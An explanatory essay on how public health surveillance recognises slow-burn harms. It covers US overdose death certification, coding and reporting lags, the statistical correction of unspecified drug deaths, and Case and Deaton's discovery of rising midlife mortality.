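# Mortality statistics, surveillance gaps and the recognition of slow-burn harms

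## How scattered cases become a visible harm

A slow-burn harm grows over years through many separate cases, with no single event that reveals it. Examples include drug overdose deaths in the United States and antibiotic-resistant infections. A doctor who treats one such patient cannot tell from that case alone whether cases are becoming more common across the country. Someone has to record the cases, count them the same way each year, and compare the counts.

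In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the political scientists Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) describe a related idea, the "creeping crisis". This is a threat that builds slowly, surfaces in scattered incidents, and receives uneven attention and too weak a response. Their examples include the overprescription of antibiotics. They distinguish the threat itself, which grows whether or not anyone notices it, from the shared sense of a threat, which forms through a social process that can take years. Recognition is the point in that social process at which those able to act accept that a harm is real, large and growing.

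Public health surveillance is the continuous, systematic collection and analysis of data on a harm in a population. Hall, Correa and colleagues reviewed the definition for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Lexicon, Definitions, and Conceptual Framework for Public Health Surveillance*. They kept its requirement that the data serve prevention or control, but chose not to require speed. A lethal outbreak calls for rapid reports, whereas a chronic disease leaves more time to intervene, so a delay of some months should do less damage when the harm is slow. Thacker, in *Public Health Surveillance in the United States*, traces the practice back to 1741, when Rhode Island required tavern keepers to report contagious disease among their patrons.

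### From a case to recognition

Seven steps lead from a single case to recognition, and a harm can drop out of sight at any of them.

1. A case occurs. It may look so much like ordinary misfortune that nobody present suspects anything new.
2. Someone records it. A doctor in a hurry, or one without a test result, may leave the important fact off the form.
3. Someone classifies the record. The list of categories may have no place for a new harm, or the case definition (the written criteria for what counts as an instance) may be so loose that coders scatter similar cases over several headings.
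4. Local offices send the records on and a central office adds them up. Records can arrive late, or the adding-up can stop: CDC issued no monthly overdose update between September 2025 and 14 January 2026, a gap that included a federal shutdown, according to Filter's *Delayed CDC Data Show the Drop in Overdose Deaths Has Slowed Down* (2026).
5. An analyst compares the total with a baseline, the level expected without the harm. If the analyst takes the baseline from years in which the harm was already growing, the difference comes out too small.
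6. The analyst assigns the difference to a cause. Several things may have changed at once. CDC credits the recent fall in American overdose deaths to wider access to the overdose-reversal drug naloxone, more treatment and a changed drug supply, but has not worked out the share of each, as Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, points out.
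7. People able to act accept the result. They may ignore it, or deny it. American politicians avoided the subject of AIDS for years, and Boin and colleagues date the Reagan administration's change of mind to 1985, when the film star Rock Hudson died of the disease.

Losses in the early steps do not by themselves hide a trend. If doctors and coders miss half of all cases every year, the number recorded still doubles when the number of cases doubles. Hall and colleagues write that systems that collect case reports rarely capture every case, and that their operators aim instead to capture a consistent proportion. If that proportion changes, a harm can appear to worsen because recording improved, or to ease because recording got worse.

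### Rates, causes and baselines

A death rate is the number of deaths in a period divided by the number of people who could have died in it, usually multiplied by 100,000. Both figures have to describe the same people, and sometimes they do not. American death certificates often give the wrong race for American Indian and Alaska Native people, so those deaths are missing from the group's numerator even though the people are counted in its denominator. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026), a brief from CDC's National Center for Health Statistics, puts the resulting underestimate of their death rates at about 34%.

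Age causes a different difficulty. Take an invented town of 100,000 people in which 1,000 die each year. Suppose 80,000 of them are under 65, of whom 200 die, and 20,000 are older, of whom 800 die. If the older group later grows to 25,000 and the younger shrinks to 75,000, deaths rise to about 1,188 a year although nobody's risk has changed. Age adjustment removes this effect. The statistician works out the death rate in each age group and averages those rates using fixed weights:

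age-adjusted rate = sum over age groups of (group's share of a standard population × group's death rate)

With the town's original age shares as the standard, the adjusted rate is 0.8 × 250 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 1,000 per 100,000, both before and after the population ages. American statisticians use the US population of 2000 as their standard.

Determining the cause of death requires its own rules because a death certificate usually lists several conditions. American certificates allow one main cause and up to 20 more, according to *Reported co-infection deaths are more common in early adulthood*, a study of infection deaths. Coders translate the entries into International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, and the ICD's rules determine the underlying cause of death, the single disease or injury judged to have started the chain of events that led to death. The other conditions are recorded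 as multiple causes. The United States has used the tenth revision, ICD-10, since 1999, and CDC warns that every revision change has caused breaks in cause-of-death trends.

Overdose statistics use both kinds of cause. CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts* counts a death as an overdose if its underlying cause is drug poisoning, whether by accident (codes X40–X44), suicide (X60–X64), homicide (X85) or with undetermined intent (Y10–Y14). The multiple causes identify the drugs, with T40.4 covering fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids and T40.5 covering cocaine. An overdose death with both drugs on the certificate adds one to the overdose total and one to each drug's count, so the counts by drug can add up to more than the total.

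Excess deaths are observed deaths minus the deaths expected under a stated baseline. The baseline may be the average of earlier years, a projection of their trend, or an estimate for hypothetical conditions. *Epidemiology and excess mortality of antimicrobial resistance in bacteraemias among cancer patients*, a study of hospitals in Oxford and Oslo, compared deaths within 30 days of a bloodstream infection with an estimate of how many would have occurred if none of the bacteria had resisted treatment. The accuracy of this kind of excess depends on the model used to make the estimate.

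### The town's new cause of death

Suppose that 20 of the town's 1,000 yearly deaths come from a new cause, and that this number doubles every five years. The population, its age mix and all other risks stay the same. How long would it take for anyone to see the rise?

Even a complete count of deaths varies by chance from year to year. In *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues measure this variation by the square root of the count. For 1,000 deaths the square root is about 32, and 95% of years should fall within 1.96 times the square root, or between 938 and 1,062 deaths. For small counts they use a lopsided range, since deaths cannot fall below zero, and 20 deaths gives roughly 12 to 31.

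| Year | Deaths from the new cause (chance range at the start: 12–31) | All deaths (chance range at the start: 938–1,062) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 35 | 1,015 |
| 5 | 40 | 1,020 |
| 10 | 80 | 1,060 |
| 11 | 92 | 1,072 |
| 15 | 160 | 1,140 |

A separate count of deaths from the new cause leaves its range in year four, but the total doesn't leave its own range until year eleven. The growth of the new cause causes about 20 extra deaths in the first three years and about 260 by the end of year ten. These are expected values, and chance could move either date by a year or two.

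The gap remains under the stricter test that Kochanek and colleagues use to compare one year's figure with another's, which allows for chance in both. The separate count passes this test in year six, and the total passes it in year thirteen.

Real totals also vary more than the square root would imply, because a bad influenza season or a heatwave kills many people at once. Brillinger's models of deaths among Canadian women fit substantially better when they allowed for extra variation of this kind. If the town's total ordinarily varied twice as much, it would not leave its ordinary range until year fifteen.

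Pooling towns makes a rise much easier to detect. In a hundred such towns the total is 100,000 deaths and the chance range is only about 620 either side, so the rise in all deaths would show in year two. But pooling doesn't remove the effect of a bad winter that hits every town, and it can hide a local rise within a national fall. In the year to March 2026 the United States had nearly 68,000 overdose deaths by CDC's estimate, about 9,500 fewer than the year before, yet Jennings found increases in 430 counties. Some of those increases will be due to chance, since they include any county that went from 11 deaths to 13. Jennings could not determine the direction in nearly half of all counties, because CDC withholds exact county counts between one and nine.

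Counting a cause separately is harder than the example suggests, because someone must have created the category before the rise began or be able to re-sort old records. An analyst who watches a hundred causes this way should also expect two or three to cross their upper limits every year by chance alone, so the town's health officer would do well to look at year five before raising the alarm.

### Two counting problems

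The count of overdose deaths comes close to the separate count in the town. Medical examiners and coroners write the cause on a certificate, the ICD has codes for it, and a central office can add up the codes, though slowly because toxicology tests take time. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2003–2023* (Garnett and Miniño, 2024) reports that the age-adjusted American rate rose from 8.9 per 100,000 in 2003 to 32.6 in 2022. The rate has since fallen, and CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives an estimate of 69,973 deaths for 2025.

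Antibiotic resistance is the ability of bacteria to survive drugs meant to kill them. Because it is a property of the bacteria and not a disease, a patient's death is attributed to pneumonia or sepsis, and the resistance that made the infection hard to treat is seldom recorded on the death certificate. *Global disease burden due to antibiotic resistance*, a review of the evidence, reports that ICD-10 covers resistance only through special codes that are rarely used.

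In *Antimicrobial resistance and death certification*, Baltas, Rawson and colleagues (2024) measured how often death certificates at one London hospital trust omitted resistance. Of the 758 patients who died there in 2022, two investigators separately reviewed the records of those with a positive laboratory sample in their last 28 days, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that resistance had caused 32 of the deaths. Infection appeared on 20 of those 32 certificates and resistance on none. The figure of 32 depends on a new and broad case definition, which includes 18 deaths involving bacteria that are naturally resistant to certain drugs. Only the other 14 deaths involved resistance that the bacteria had acquired, and the certificates omitted it in those cases too.

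For overdoses, then, the main work is to complete and speed up an existing count. For resistance, someone has to link laboratory results to patients' records, which is why the World Health Organization tracks it through laboratories. They then have to judge what would have happened otherwise. Robles Aguilar (2026), in *1990–2021 trend in fatal burden from infections resistant to antibiotics*, presents two ways to do this. Attributable deaths are those that would not have occurred if the resistant infections had been treatable, while associated deaths are those that would not have occurred if there had been no resistant infection at all. The second number is always larger, and readers can easily confuse the two when the baseline isn't stated.

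### Is measurement a precondition for recognition?

People in public health tend to see a strong link between measurement and action. David Satcher, US Surgeon General from 1998 to 2002, said that "we can't do anything without surveillance", which Thacker quotes with approval. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006) opens its discussion of surveillance with an anonymous saying, "What gets measured gets done." Satcher's claim is that measurement is necessary for action, while the saying implies that it is sufficient.

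Thacker's own history includes a case that is awkward for Satcher, because officials recognised the harm before they had a system for measuring it. In the spring of 1955, some Americans developed polio after receiving the new polio vaccine, and the Surgeon General halted the programme. CDC's epidemiologists then set up national surveillance, with daily reports from every state, and within weeks they traced the fault to one manufacturer. But that harm was sudden and followed an injection that everyone remembered. Slow-burn harms lack such a clue. Anne Case and Angus Deaton, for example, found the rise in midlife deaths among white Americans by comparing death rates over many years.

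The definition of recognition suggests that counting is hardest to do without when the claim is that a harm is large or growing. A few well-described cases may persuade a minister that a harm is real, but its size and growth are matters of number, even if people may come to believe in them because of poor numbers or the death of somebody famous. The question is whether measurement is a precondition for recognition, so that those able to act must have a count before they can accept a slow-burn harm, or whether a count only leads them to accept it sooner. It also matters how often they have had a good count and done nothing. The same questions apply to diffuse AI harm, a slow-burn harm to which the use of AI systems contributes, spread over many people and institutions, though somebody would first have to decide what to record.

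## How overdose deaths are certified, coded and delayed

Suppose a man of 40 dies alone at home after taking cocaine that a dealer has mixed with fentanyl. Based on figures for 2023, almost three months would pass before his death had an even chance of being included in the national overdose count, and the record might not mention fentanyl. This is true even though his should be an easy case, since the United States already has a category for such deaths and a central office to count them.

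### From the scene to the national file

State laws require an official to investigate deaths that are sudden, unexplained or unnatural. Depending on the place, that official is either a medical examiner, who must be a physician, or a coroner, who is usually elected and may have no medical training. Peppin, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong*, report that only one of Georgia's 154 coroners in 2016 was a physician, and that some also worked as plumbers or hairdressers.

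An investigator examines the scene, decides whether the case needs an autopsy, and sends samples for toxicology. The United States has no nationally accepted standard for postmortem toxicology. *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* (Slavova, Delcher and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that only 51–75% of medical examiners and coroners always request fentanyl and heroin tests. If a county tests for cocaine but not fentanyl, the certificate for a death involving both drugs will list only cocaine.

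Laboratory results can take weeks, so the certifier may first file the certificate with the manner of death marked "pending investigation". The state registers the certificate and sends it to CDC's National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which typically gives such a death the code R99, for an unknown cause. At this stage the death is counted in the national total of deaths but not in the total of overdoses.

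Once the results arrive, the certifier fills in the cause. Part I of the certificate is for the chain of events that led to death, Part II for other contributing conditions, and a further box for how the injury happened. Under professional guidance, certifiers should name each drug that helped cause the death and leave out drugs that were merely present. This is hard when the blood contains several drugs, because a pathologist usually can't separate their effects. According to Slavova and colleagues, certifiers customarily list every drug found in more than trace amounts.

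The state sends the certifier's wording to the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), where software or a human coder turns it into ICD-10 codes. If the certificate attributes an accidental overdose to fentanyl and cocaine, the death receives one underlying-cause code for accidental drug poisoning, plus T40.4 for fentanyl and T40.5 for cocaine. If the certifier writes only "drug overdose", the only drug code is T50.9, for unspecified drugs, and the death is included in the overdose total but not in the count for any specific drug.

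The coding software does not check whether the certifier was right. A state registrar can return a poor certificate for correction, but Peppin and colleagues cite several studies in which this rarely happened. Slavova and colleagues point out that no single agency is responsible for data quality from the death scene to the national file.

### How long the records take

NCHS saves a copy of its death file at the end of every week. Cisewski, Ahmad and Rossen (2025), in *Timeliness of Death Certificate Data by Jurisdiction and Selected Causes of Death*, used these copies to measure the reporting lag for deaths in 2023. For each week of deaths, they calculated completeness, the number of records available after a given delay divided by the number in the final file. They then averaged the results over the year.

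The last column of the table applies their overdose figures to an invented country with 2,000 overdose deaths every week, close to the American average for 2023.

| Weeks since death | All causes | Suicide | Homicide | Overdose | Overdose deaths on file, if 2,000 occur every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.3% | 33.4% | 21.6% | 3.0% | 60 |
| 8 | 97.3% | 77.6% | 72.6% | 26.1% | 522 |
| 13 | 99.0% | 89.1% | 85.5% | 57.4% | 1,148 |
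| 16 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 89.3% | 70.0% | 1,400 |
| 26 | 99.8% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 89.5% | 1,790 |
| 33 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 95.1% | 1,902 |

A plot of the last column by week of death would show a steep decline, from 1,400 deaths 16 weeks back to 522 deaths 8 weeks back, even though the actual weekly number had not changed. The lag could even hide a doubling of deaths. If deaths had risen from 2,000 to 4,000 a week four weeks ago, the file would show 120 for that week, fewer than the 130 for the week before.

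Toxicology probably accounts for much of the difference in delay between causes of death. Firearm deaths also go to a medical examiner or coroner, but the investigator can usually see what killed the person, and 82.6% of these deaths were on file after eight weeks. Reporting speed also varies by state. After four weeks, most states had submitted more than 70% of all their death records, but Louisiana had submitted 60.3% and Alaska 54.0%.

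Electronic filing and faster processing have nearly removed the lag for deaths as a whole. Completeness at 13 weeks rose from 83.9% for deaths in 2015 to 94.6% in 2017 and 99.0% in 2023. Reporting of overdose deaths has improved much less. NCHS had about 83% of them after six months in the mid-2010s, and 89.5% after 26 weeks for 2023. Laboratory tests and investigations still take time, and a death isn't included in the overdose count while its cause is pending, even if the certificate arrives early.

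### Adjusting the recent months

CDC deals with the lag partly by waiting and partly by publishing twelve-month totals, so that the incomplete recent weeks are only part of each figure. NCHS's 2018 report *Method to Adjust Provisional Counts of Drug Overdose Deaths for Underreporting* describes a six-month wait, after which the twelve-month totals were 93% to 98% complete. That is much better than the weekly figures, but at 93% completeness, a steady 104,000 overdose deaths a year would still appear as about 96,700, a false fall of 7%. Completeness also varied widely by state. For twelve-month periods ending in July, it was 77% in New York State outside New York City and over 99% in Virginia and Oklahoma.

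NCHS therefore publishes a second, adjusted figure beside the reported one. Its statisticians took deaths from 2015 and 2016, for which they had both the early counts and the final ones, and fitted a regression that predicts how complete an early count will be:

predicted completeness = constant + effect of the closing month − 16.8 × (percentage of death records still pending)

adjusted count = reported count ÷ predicted completeness

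If a state reports 900 overdose deaths and its predicted completeness is 90%, the adjusted count is 900 ÷ 0.90, or 1,000. If another 0.5% of its death records were pending, predicted completeness would drop by 8.4 points to 81.6%, and the adjusted count for the same 900 reported deaths would be about 1,103.

The coefficient is so large because the pending percentage is a share of deaths from all causes. One percent of all American deaths in 2023 was about 31,000, compared with roughly 106,000 overdose deaths that year. A small percentage of pending records can therefore include a substantial share of overdose deaths.

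To test the method, the statisticians adjusted the figures available six months after the year ending January 2017 and compared them with those reported after fifteen months. The two agreed within 2% for the country and for 29 of the reporting areas. The adjusted figure was more than 5% too low in Connecticut and the District of Columbia, and more than 5% above the later count in six states. Those six states still had many pending records after fifteen months, so their later counts were probably too low.

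The method depends on delays staying about the same. If a state clears its backlog faster than before, the old factor will inflate its count, and if a laboratory falls behind, the factor may be too small. Some states also withhold a certificate until the cause is known, so their data can be late even when few records are pending, and the regression cannot detect this. CDC's current dashboard carries a similar warning that the adjustment is for typical delays and may not fully make up for longer ones.

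For these reasons NCHS held that nobody can confirm a decline until the final data arrive, about eleven months after the end of the year. NCHS published the final figures for 2024 in January 2026, at least a year after the deaths occurred. It reported 79,384 overdose deaths and an age-adjusted rate of 23.1 per 100,000, down from 31.3 in 2023.

Leftover pending records probably did not produce that fall of 26%. Based on the coefficient from 2015 and 2016, the share of all American death records left pending would have had to rise by about 1.5 percentage points, but the whole national share in the provisional data for 2017 was between 0.18% and 0.33%. Rates also fell for both sexes and in every age group, though by only about 9% among people aged 65 and over. Among researchers trying to explain the fall, Dasgupta (2026) draws parallels with the courses of COVID-19 and homicide in *Causes of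 the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*.

### What the codes leave out

A certificate can be prompt and correct and still lose information when someone codes it. ICD-10 has few categories for opioids:

| Code | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T40.0 | Opium | |
| T40.1 | Heroin | |
| T40.2 | Other opioids (natural and semisynthetic) | Oxycodone, hydrocodone, morphine, codeine |
| T40.3 | Methadone | |
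| T40.4 | Other synthetic narcotics | Fentanyl, tramadol, nitazenes |
| T40.5 | Cocaine (a narcotic in this scheme, not an opioid) | |
| T40.6 | Other and unspecified narcotics | A certificate with only "opiate" or "opioid" |
| T50.9 | Other and unspecified drugs | A certificate with only "drug overdose" |

The code T40.4 covers both tramadol, a prescription painkiller, and nitazenes, potent synthetic opioids that mostly come from illegal sellers. It also covers fentanyl, whether it came from a hospital or an illegal laboratory. For years CDC counted every death coded T40.2 to T40.4 as a "prescription opioid" death. That label was fair until illegally made fentanyl began to spread in 2013 and 2014, and deaths that involved no prescription pushed up the count. A CDC group later proposed dropping T40.4 from the definition. The effect would differ greatly by state, because in 2016 T40.4 was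 recorded for fewer than 20% of these deaths in Utah and more than 80% in New Hampshire.

Peppin and colleagues blame CDC for not correcting the error sooner and believe that it kept officials focused on doctors and their patients for too long. They also object to counting deaths by drug at all, because most of these deaths involve a mixture. Almost 80% of synthetic opioid deaths in 2016 also involved another drug or alcohol. Neither the fentanyl count nor the cocaine count shows that the man in the example took both. An analyst can recover the combination from the individual records, which keep all the codes. The information is lost when CDC adds up the data, so it is easier to restore than a missing name.

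Whether a death certificate names the drug involved in an overdose depends heavily on who certifies the death. In a comparison that Slavova and colleagues report, certificates named a drug in 92% of overdose deaths in states with a central medical examiner's office, 71% in states where medical examiners work county by county, and 62% in states with county coroners. The gap between the two medical examiner systems, which both rely on physicians, is larger than the gap between county medical examiners and elected lay coroners. This suggests that a single office with one set of rules may matter more than a medical degree.

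Limited funding may also help explain why some states use T50.9 more than others. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Opioid Crisis* (2019) observes that rural counties have less to spend on investigating suspicious deaths, and describes the five states that used T50.9 most as largely rural. Pennsylvania, one of the five, fits this explanation poorly.

States' classification of the manner of death varies just as much. In 2016, Maryland classified 68% of its drug-poisoning deaths as being of undetermined intent, compared with 1% in Connecticut. This does not affect the overdose total, which includes every manner of death, but it makes comparing drug suicides between the two states nearly worthless.

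### Estimating the missing opioids

Two research groups estimated how many unspecified overdose deaths involved opioids. Buchanich, Balmert and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Incomplete Death Certificates on Estimates of Unintentional Opioid-Related Overdose*, sorted all 438,607 accidental overdose deaths from 1999 to 2015 into opioid, non-opioid and unspecified. They assumed that, within each state and year, opioids were as common among the unspecified deaths as among the others.

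Suppose a state records 1,000 overdose deaths, and the drug is unspecified in 350 of them. Of the other 650, 500 (76.9%) involved an opioid. If opioids were involved in the same share of the unspecified deaths, they account for about 269 more, which raises the estimate from 500 opioid deaths to 769. Without that assumption, the certificates establish only that the true number is between 500 and 850.

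The abstract describes the calculation slightly differently, taking the opioid share "among all overdose deaths". Read literally, that share would be 500 out of 1,000, and the estimate would be 675. Slavova and colleagues, including Buchanich, describe it as a share of deaths with specified drugs, and Pennsylvania's result confirms this version. According to PhillyVoice, reallocation raised the state's 2015 opioid death rate from 9.9 to 20.12 per 100,000. The literal version could never double a count, because it raises the count by the percentage of all overdose deaths that are unspecified, which is less than 100%. The other version gives Pennsylvania's result if about 51% of its overdose deaths were unspecified.

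Over the whole period, Buchanich and colleagues reclassified more than 70,000 deaths as opioid-related. In five states (Alabama, Indiana, Louisiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania), more than 35% of accidental overdoses had been recorded without specifying the drug.

The abstract gives the wrong number of unspecified deaths for 2015. It reports a 220% rise, from 2,255 in 1999 to 29,383 in 2015, but a 220% rise from 2,255 would bring the number to about 7,200. The abstract also gives 29,383 as the number of opioid deaths in 2015, so someone probably copied it into the wrong place. If both counts were right, the three groups would add up to 66,271 accidental deaths, but CDC's *Increases in Drug and Opioid-Involved Overdose Deaths* reports only 52,404 overdose deaths of every kind in the country that year.

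The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Investigators might skip laboratory tests when a syringe makes the cause look obvious, in which case opioids would be involved in a larger share of the unspecified deaths than of the rest. The share would be smaller if certifiers tended to stop trying to identify the drug when older patients had taken many medicines. In a release from UPMC, the medical centre affiliated with her university, Buchanich described this assumption as the study's main one and called for further work on why certifiers leave the drug out.

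*Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012* (Ruhm, 2016) used more of the information on each certificate. Ruhm first compared states that named a drug on more than 89.6% of overdose certificates with states that did so on fewer than 68.8%. In 2012 the two groups had similar overdose death rates, 13.4 and 14.1 per 100,000, but opioid painkillers appeared on 52.1% of overdose certificates in the first group and 24.7% in the second. Drug use is unlikely to have differed that much between states with such similar overdose death rates.

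The groups do differ in other ways, so Ruhm then fitted a regression to individual deaths:

probability that the certificate names a given drug = Φ(α + β × SPECIFY + γ × X)

SPECIFY is the share of overdose certificates in the person's county that named at least one drug that year. X stands for the person's characteristics (such as age, sex, race and education), the region, and the day of the week of death. The function Φ turns the sum in brackets into a probability between 0 and 1. After estimating α, β and γ from the data, Ruhm set SPECIFY to 1 for every death, as though every certificate had named a drug, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This raised the estimated share of overdose deaths involving opioid painkillers in 2012 from 38.6% to 54.3%, or from 16,007 deaths to 22,534.

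This method allows the likely cause of death to differ between a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old, which proportional reallocation within a state does not. It still assumes that similar people in the same region die of the same drugs, however well their county keeps records. Ruhm's 95% confidence interval, 53.6% to 55.0%, accounts for chance but not for the possibility that this assumption is wrong.

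As a check, Ruhm calculated whether the share of deaths with no named drug would fall close to zero if SPECIFY were 1. This tests whether the equation captures the effect of record-keeping, but it can't show which drugs the incomplete certificates omitted. Researchers could identify those drugs directly by checking the toxicology files for a sample of deaths with no named drug.

For 2015, Ruhm's method gives 12.46 opioid deaths per 100,000, 21% more than the reported 10.31. A rough version of the Buchanich calculation, with the whole country pooled and the misprint corrected, adds about 5,700 deaths to 29,383, or 20%. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic but is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both methods assume that unspecified deaths resemble the specified ones. Slavova and colleagues judge the assumptions of both methods reasonable but difficult to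 verify.

Corrections of this size change which states appear worst affected, but they do not necessarily make the epidemic's growth steeper. Route Fifty's *America's Opioid Epidemic is Way Worse Than We Realized* (2017) reports much higher rates for Pennsylvania, Indiana and Louisiana after Ruhm's adjustment. In Ruhm's later paper, *Corrected US opioid-involved drug poisoning deaths and mortality rates, 1999-2015* (2018), the percentage rise since 1999 is sometimes smaller after correction, and it depends on the starting year. The starting year matters because certifiers named a drug on 78% of overdose certificates in 1999, 73% in 2008 and 81% in 2014, so a trend that starts in 2008 partly reflects more complete certificates.

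### Recovering drug names from the text

Statistical correction is unnecessary when the certifier wrote down the drug but the assigned code doesn't identify it. NCHS and the Food and Drug Administration developed a program that searches the certifier's words. *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths* (Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad, 2026) applies this program to deaths from 2017 to 2023.

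The program searches Part I, Part II and the description of the injury for a long list of terms, including brand names, street names and misspellings. It converts each term to a standard name, so that "COCAIEN" becomes cocaine, and then groups related substances. The fentanyl group includes carfentanil, a close chemical relative of fentanyl, and norfentanyl, which the body produces as it breaks fentanyl down. The program also uses the surrounding words to determine whether the drug played a part in the death. It ignores "NOT DRUG RELATED", and it does not count an infection with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* as a methicillin overdose.

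Searching the text let statisticians count drugs that have no ICD-10 code of their own. Xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers add to fentanyl, appeared on 3,501 overdose certificates in 2021 and 6,096 in 2023. Statisticians can also add a search term after a drug has begun to spread and find the earlier certificates that mention it, which they could not do with ICD-10 codes alone.

The program cannot recover a drug that nobody tested for or wrote down, but certifiers have become better at recording drugs. An earlier NCHS report, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drugs Most Frequently Mentioned in Overdose Deaths in the US 2011-2016*, found that the share of overdose deaths with neither a drug nor a drug class on the certificate fell from 22% in 2011 to 13% in 2016. Garnett and colleagues found a drug or drug class on 88% of certificates in 2017 and 96% in 2023, and the figure for 2024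 was again 96%. The missing drug information that Buchanich and Ruhm set out to correct for has mostly gone from the national figures, though it remains in the data for the years they studied.

### When better recording looks like a rising harm

South Carolina's recorded death rate from prescription opioids, under the old definition that included fentanyl, rose from 4.7 per 100,000 in 2013 to 9.3 in 2014. At least some of the increase may reflect more complete recording. In January 2014 the state's vital statistics office began collecting the names of the drugs for every death, and the share of overdose certificates with a named drug rose from 57.7% to 94.4%.

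By a rough calculation, better recording alone would have raised the rate from 4.7 to about 7.7, in proportion to the rise in the share of certificates that named a drug. That is roughly two-thirds of the increase. The remaining third may be a real rise, or the certificates that named no drug may have involved opioids more often than the rest. Slavova and colleagues, who describe the case, also attribute the doubling mainly to better recording.

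A new laboratory test can have the same effect. Kentucky began routinely testing for gabapentin, a drug for seizures and nerve pain, in July 2014. The share of overdose victims found to have gabapentin in their bodies rose from 2.9% in 2013 to 17% in 2014, though many of the earlier victims had presumably taken it too.

Slow improvement in certification is harder to notice than sudden jumps like these, and it also affects the national figures. Deaths recorded as involving fentanyl rose by 166%, from 27,542 in 2017 to 73,297 in 2023. If each figure is scaled up to account for the certificates that named no drug that year, the increase is about 143%. Most of the rise was therefore real, but the raw counts overstate it. Recorded heroin deaths fell from 16,085 to 4,071 over the same period, and the same adjustment makes that decline slightly steeper because certifiers were becoming more likely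 to name the drug.

This error affects the total number of overdose deaths much less, because a death counts as an overdose even if the certifier names no drug. Epidemiologists therefore advise comparing states by their total overdose rates. In *VSRR Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts*, CDC tells users not to compare states' death rates for specific drugs. The total can still miss a death if the certifier never recognises it as a poisoning. In Georgia, journalists found almost three dozen shooting victims whose deaths coroners had attributed to natural causes, even though a gunshot wound is easier to see than the signs of an overdose.

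### The count in 2026

Federal cuts have reached overdose programmes, but their effect on how deaths are counted is less clear. *Drug overdose deaths declined in 2025* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes the loss of $1.7 billion in block grants and $350 million for addiction and overdose prevention. The federal agency for substance abuse and mental health has lost half its staff in two years. These cuts threaten prevention and treatment, but states register deaths separately and NCHS compiles the records, so the cuts alone are not evidence that counting has slowed.

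The clearest interruption was the gap in CDC's monthly updates around the federal shutdown. CDC has since resumed publication, and on 31 August 2026 it launched a central data channel for tracking overdose trends (CDC, 2026). The timeliness study covers deaths in 2023, before the cuts, so it cannot settle whether records now take longer to arrive. Repeating the study for deaths in 2025 would settle this.

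The most recent national figures, including the 12% fall in the year to March 2026, are still provisional. Because some records arrive late, the newer of two years being compared is usually less complete, so a county where deaths rose slightly may appear to have had no rise. Jennings found increases in 430 counties but may have missed others for this reason. If NCHS keeps to last year's timetable, it will publish final figures for 2025 in early 2027.

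## How the rise in American midlife deaths was found and explained

By 2015, death rates among middle-aged white Americans had been above their late-1990s level for years, but the rise did not appear in the government's regular mortality reports. Anne Case and Angus Deaton, economists at Princeton University, found it in data that others had already collected, and reported it in *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans* (2015). They took American deaths from CDC files, population figures from census surveys, and foreign death rates from an international database, then split the American deaths by age, race and education.

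They focused on white non-Hispanic Americans aged 45 to 54. From 1978 to 1998, the death rate of white Americans in this age range fell by about 2% a year, the same pace as in France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Sweden. After 1998, death rates in those six countries kept falling at that pace, while the rate for white non-Hispanic Americans rose by about 0.5% a year. Between 1999 and 2013 it rose by 33.9 deaths per 100,000 people, to 415.4.

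The table shows how deaths per 100,000 people aged 45 to 54 changed from 1999 to 2013. Poisoning here means drug and alcohol poisoning that was either accidental or of undetermined intent.

| Group | All causes | Poisoning | Suicide | Chronic liver disease | All-cause rate in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White non-Hispanic | +33.9 | +22.2 | +9.5 | +5.3 | 415.4 |
| – high school or less | +134.4 | +44.3 | +17.0 | +12.2 | 735.8 |
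| – some college | −3.3 | +14.6 | +6.0 | +3.0 | 287.8 |
| – bachelor's degree or more | −57.0 | +4.6 | +3.3 | −0.8 | 178.1 |
| Black non-Hispanic | −214.8 | +3.7 | +0.9 | −9.5 | 581.9 |
| Hispanic | −63.6 | +4.3 | +0.2 | −3.5 | 269.6 |

Among white non-Hispanic Americans in midlife, the combined death rate from poisoning, suicide and liver disease rose by 37.0 per 100,000, slightly more than the rise in the overall death rate. The rate from all other causes therefore fell by only 3.1 per 100,000, or less than 1%, in fourteen years. Death certificates that don't name the drug involved hardly affect the poisoning figures.

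The whole rise came from people with no more than a high school education. In that group, the death rate from the three causes rose by 73.5, just over half of the total increase of 134.4. Other causes added about 61, and researchers later suspected mainly heart disease and smoking. The three education groups kept roughly the same shares of the population throughout, so the rise did not come from healthier people moving out of the least educated group.

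### Why the rise went unreported

Case and Deaton suggest that the CDC's reports may have missed the rise because seeing it requires splitting deaths by both age and race. Death rates kept falling among white Americans aged 65 to 74, and among Black and Hispanic Americans in midlife. Any figure that combined these groups with middle-aged white people would have mixed falling death rates with rising ones.

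Life expectancy at birth, the most widely quoted measure, is particularly poor at revealing a rise in midlife deaths. In a follow-up paper, *Mortality and morbidity in the 21st century* (2017), Case and Deaton point out that saving a child raises life expectancy much more than saving someone in midlife. Falling death rates among children and the elderly can therefore hide rising rates in between. Many news reports on the 2015 paper nonetheless claimed it had shown a fall in life expectancy.

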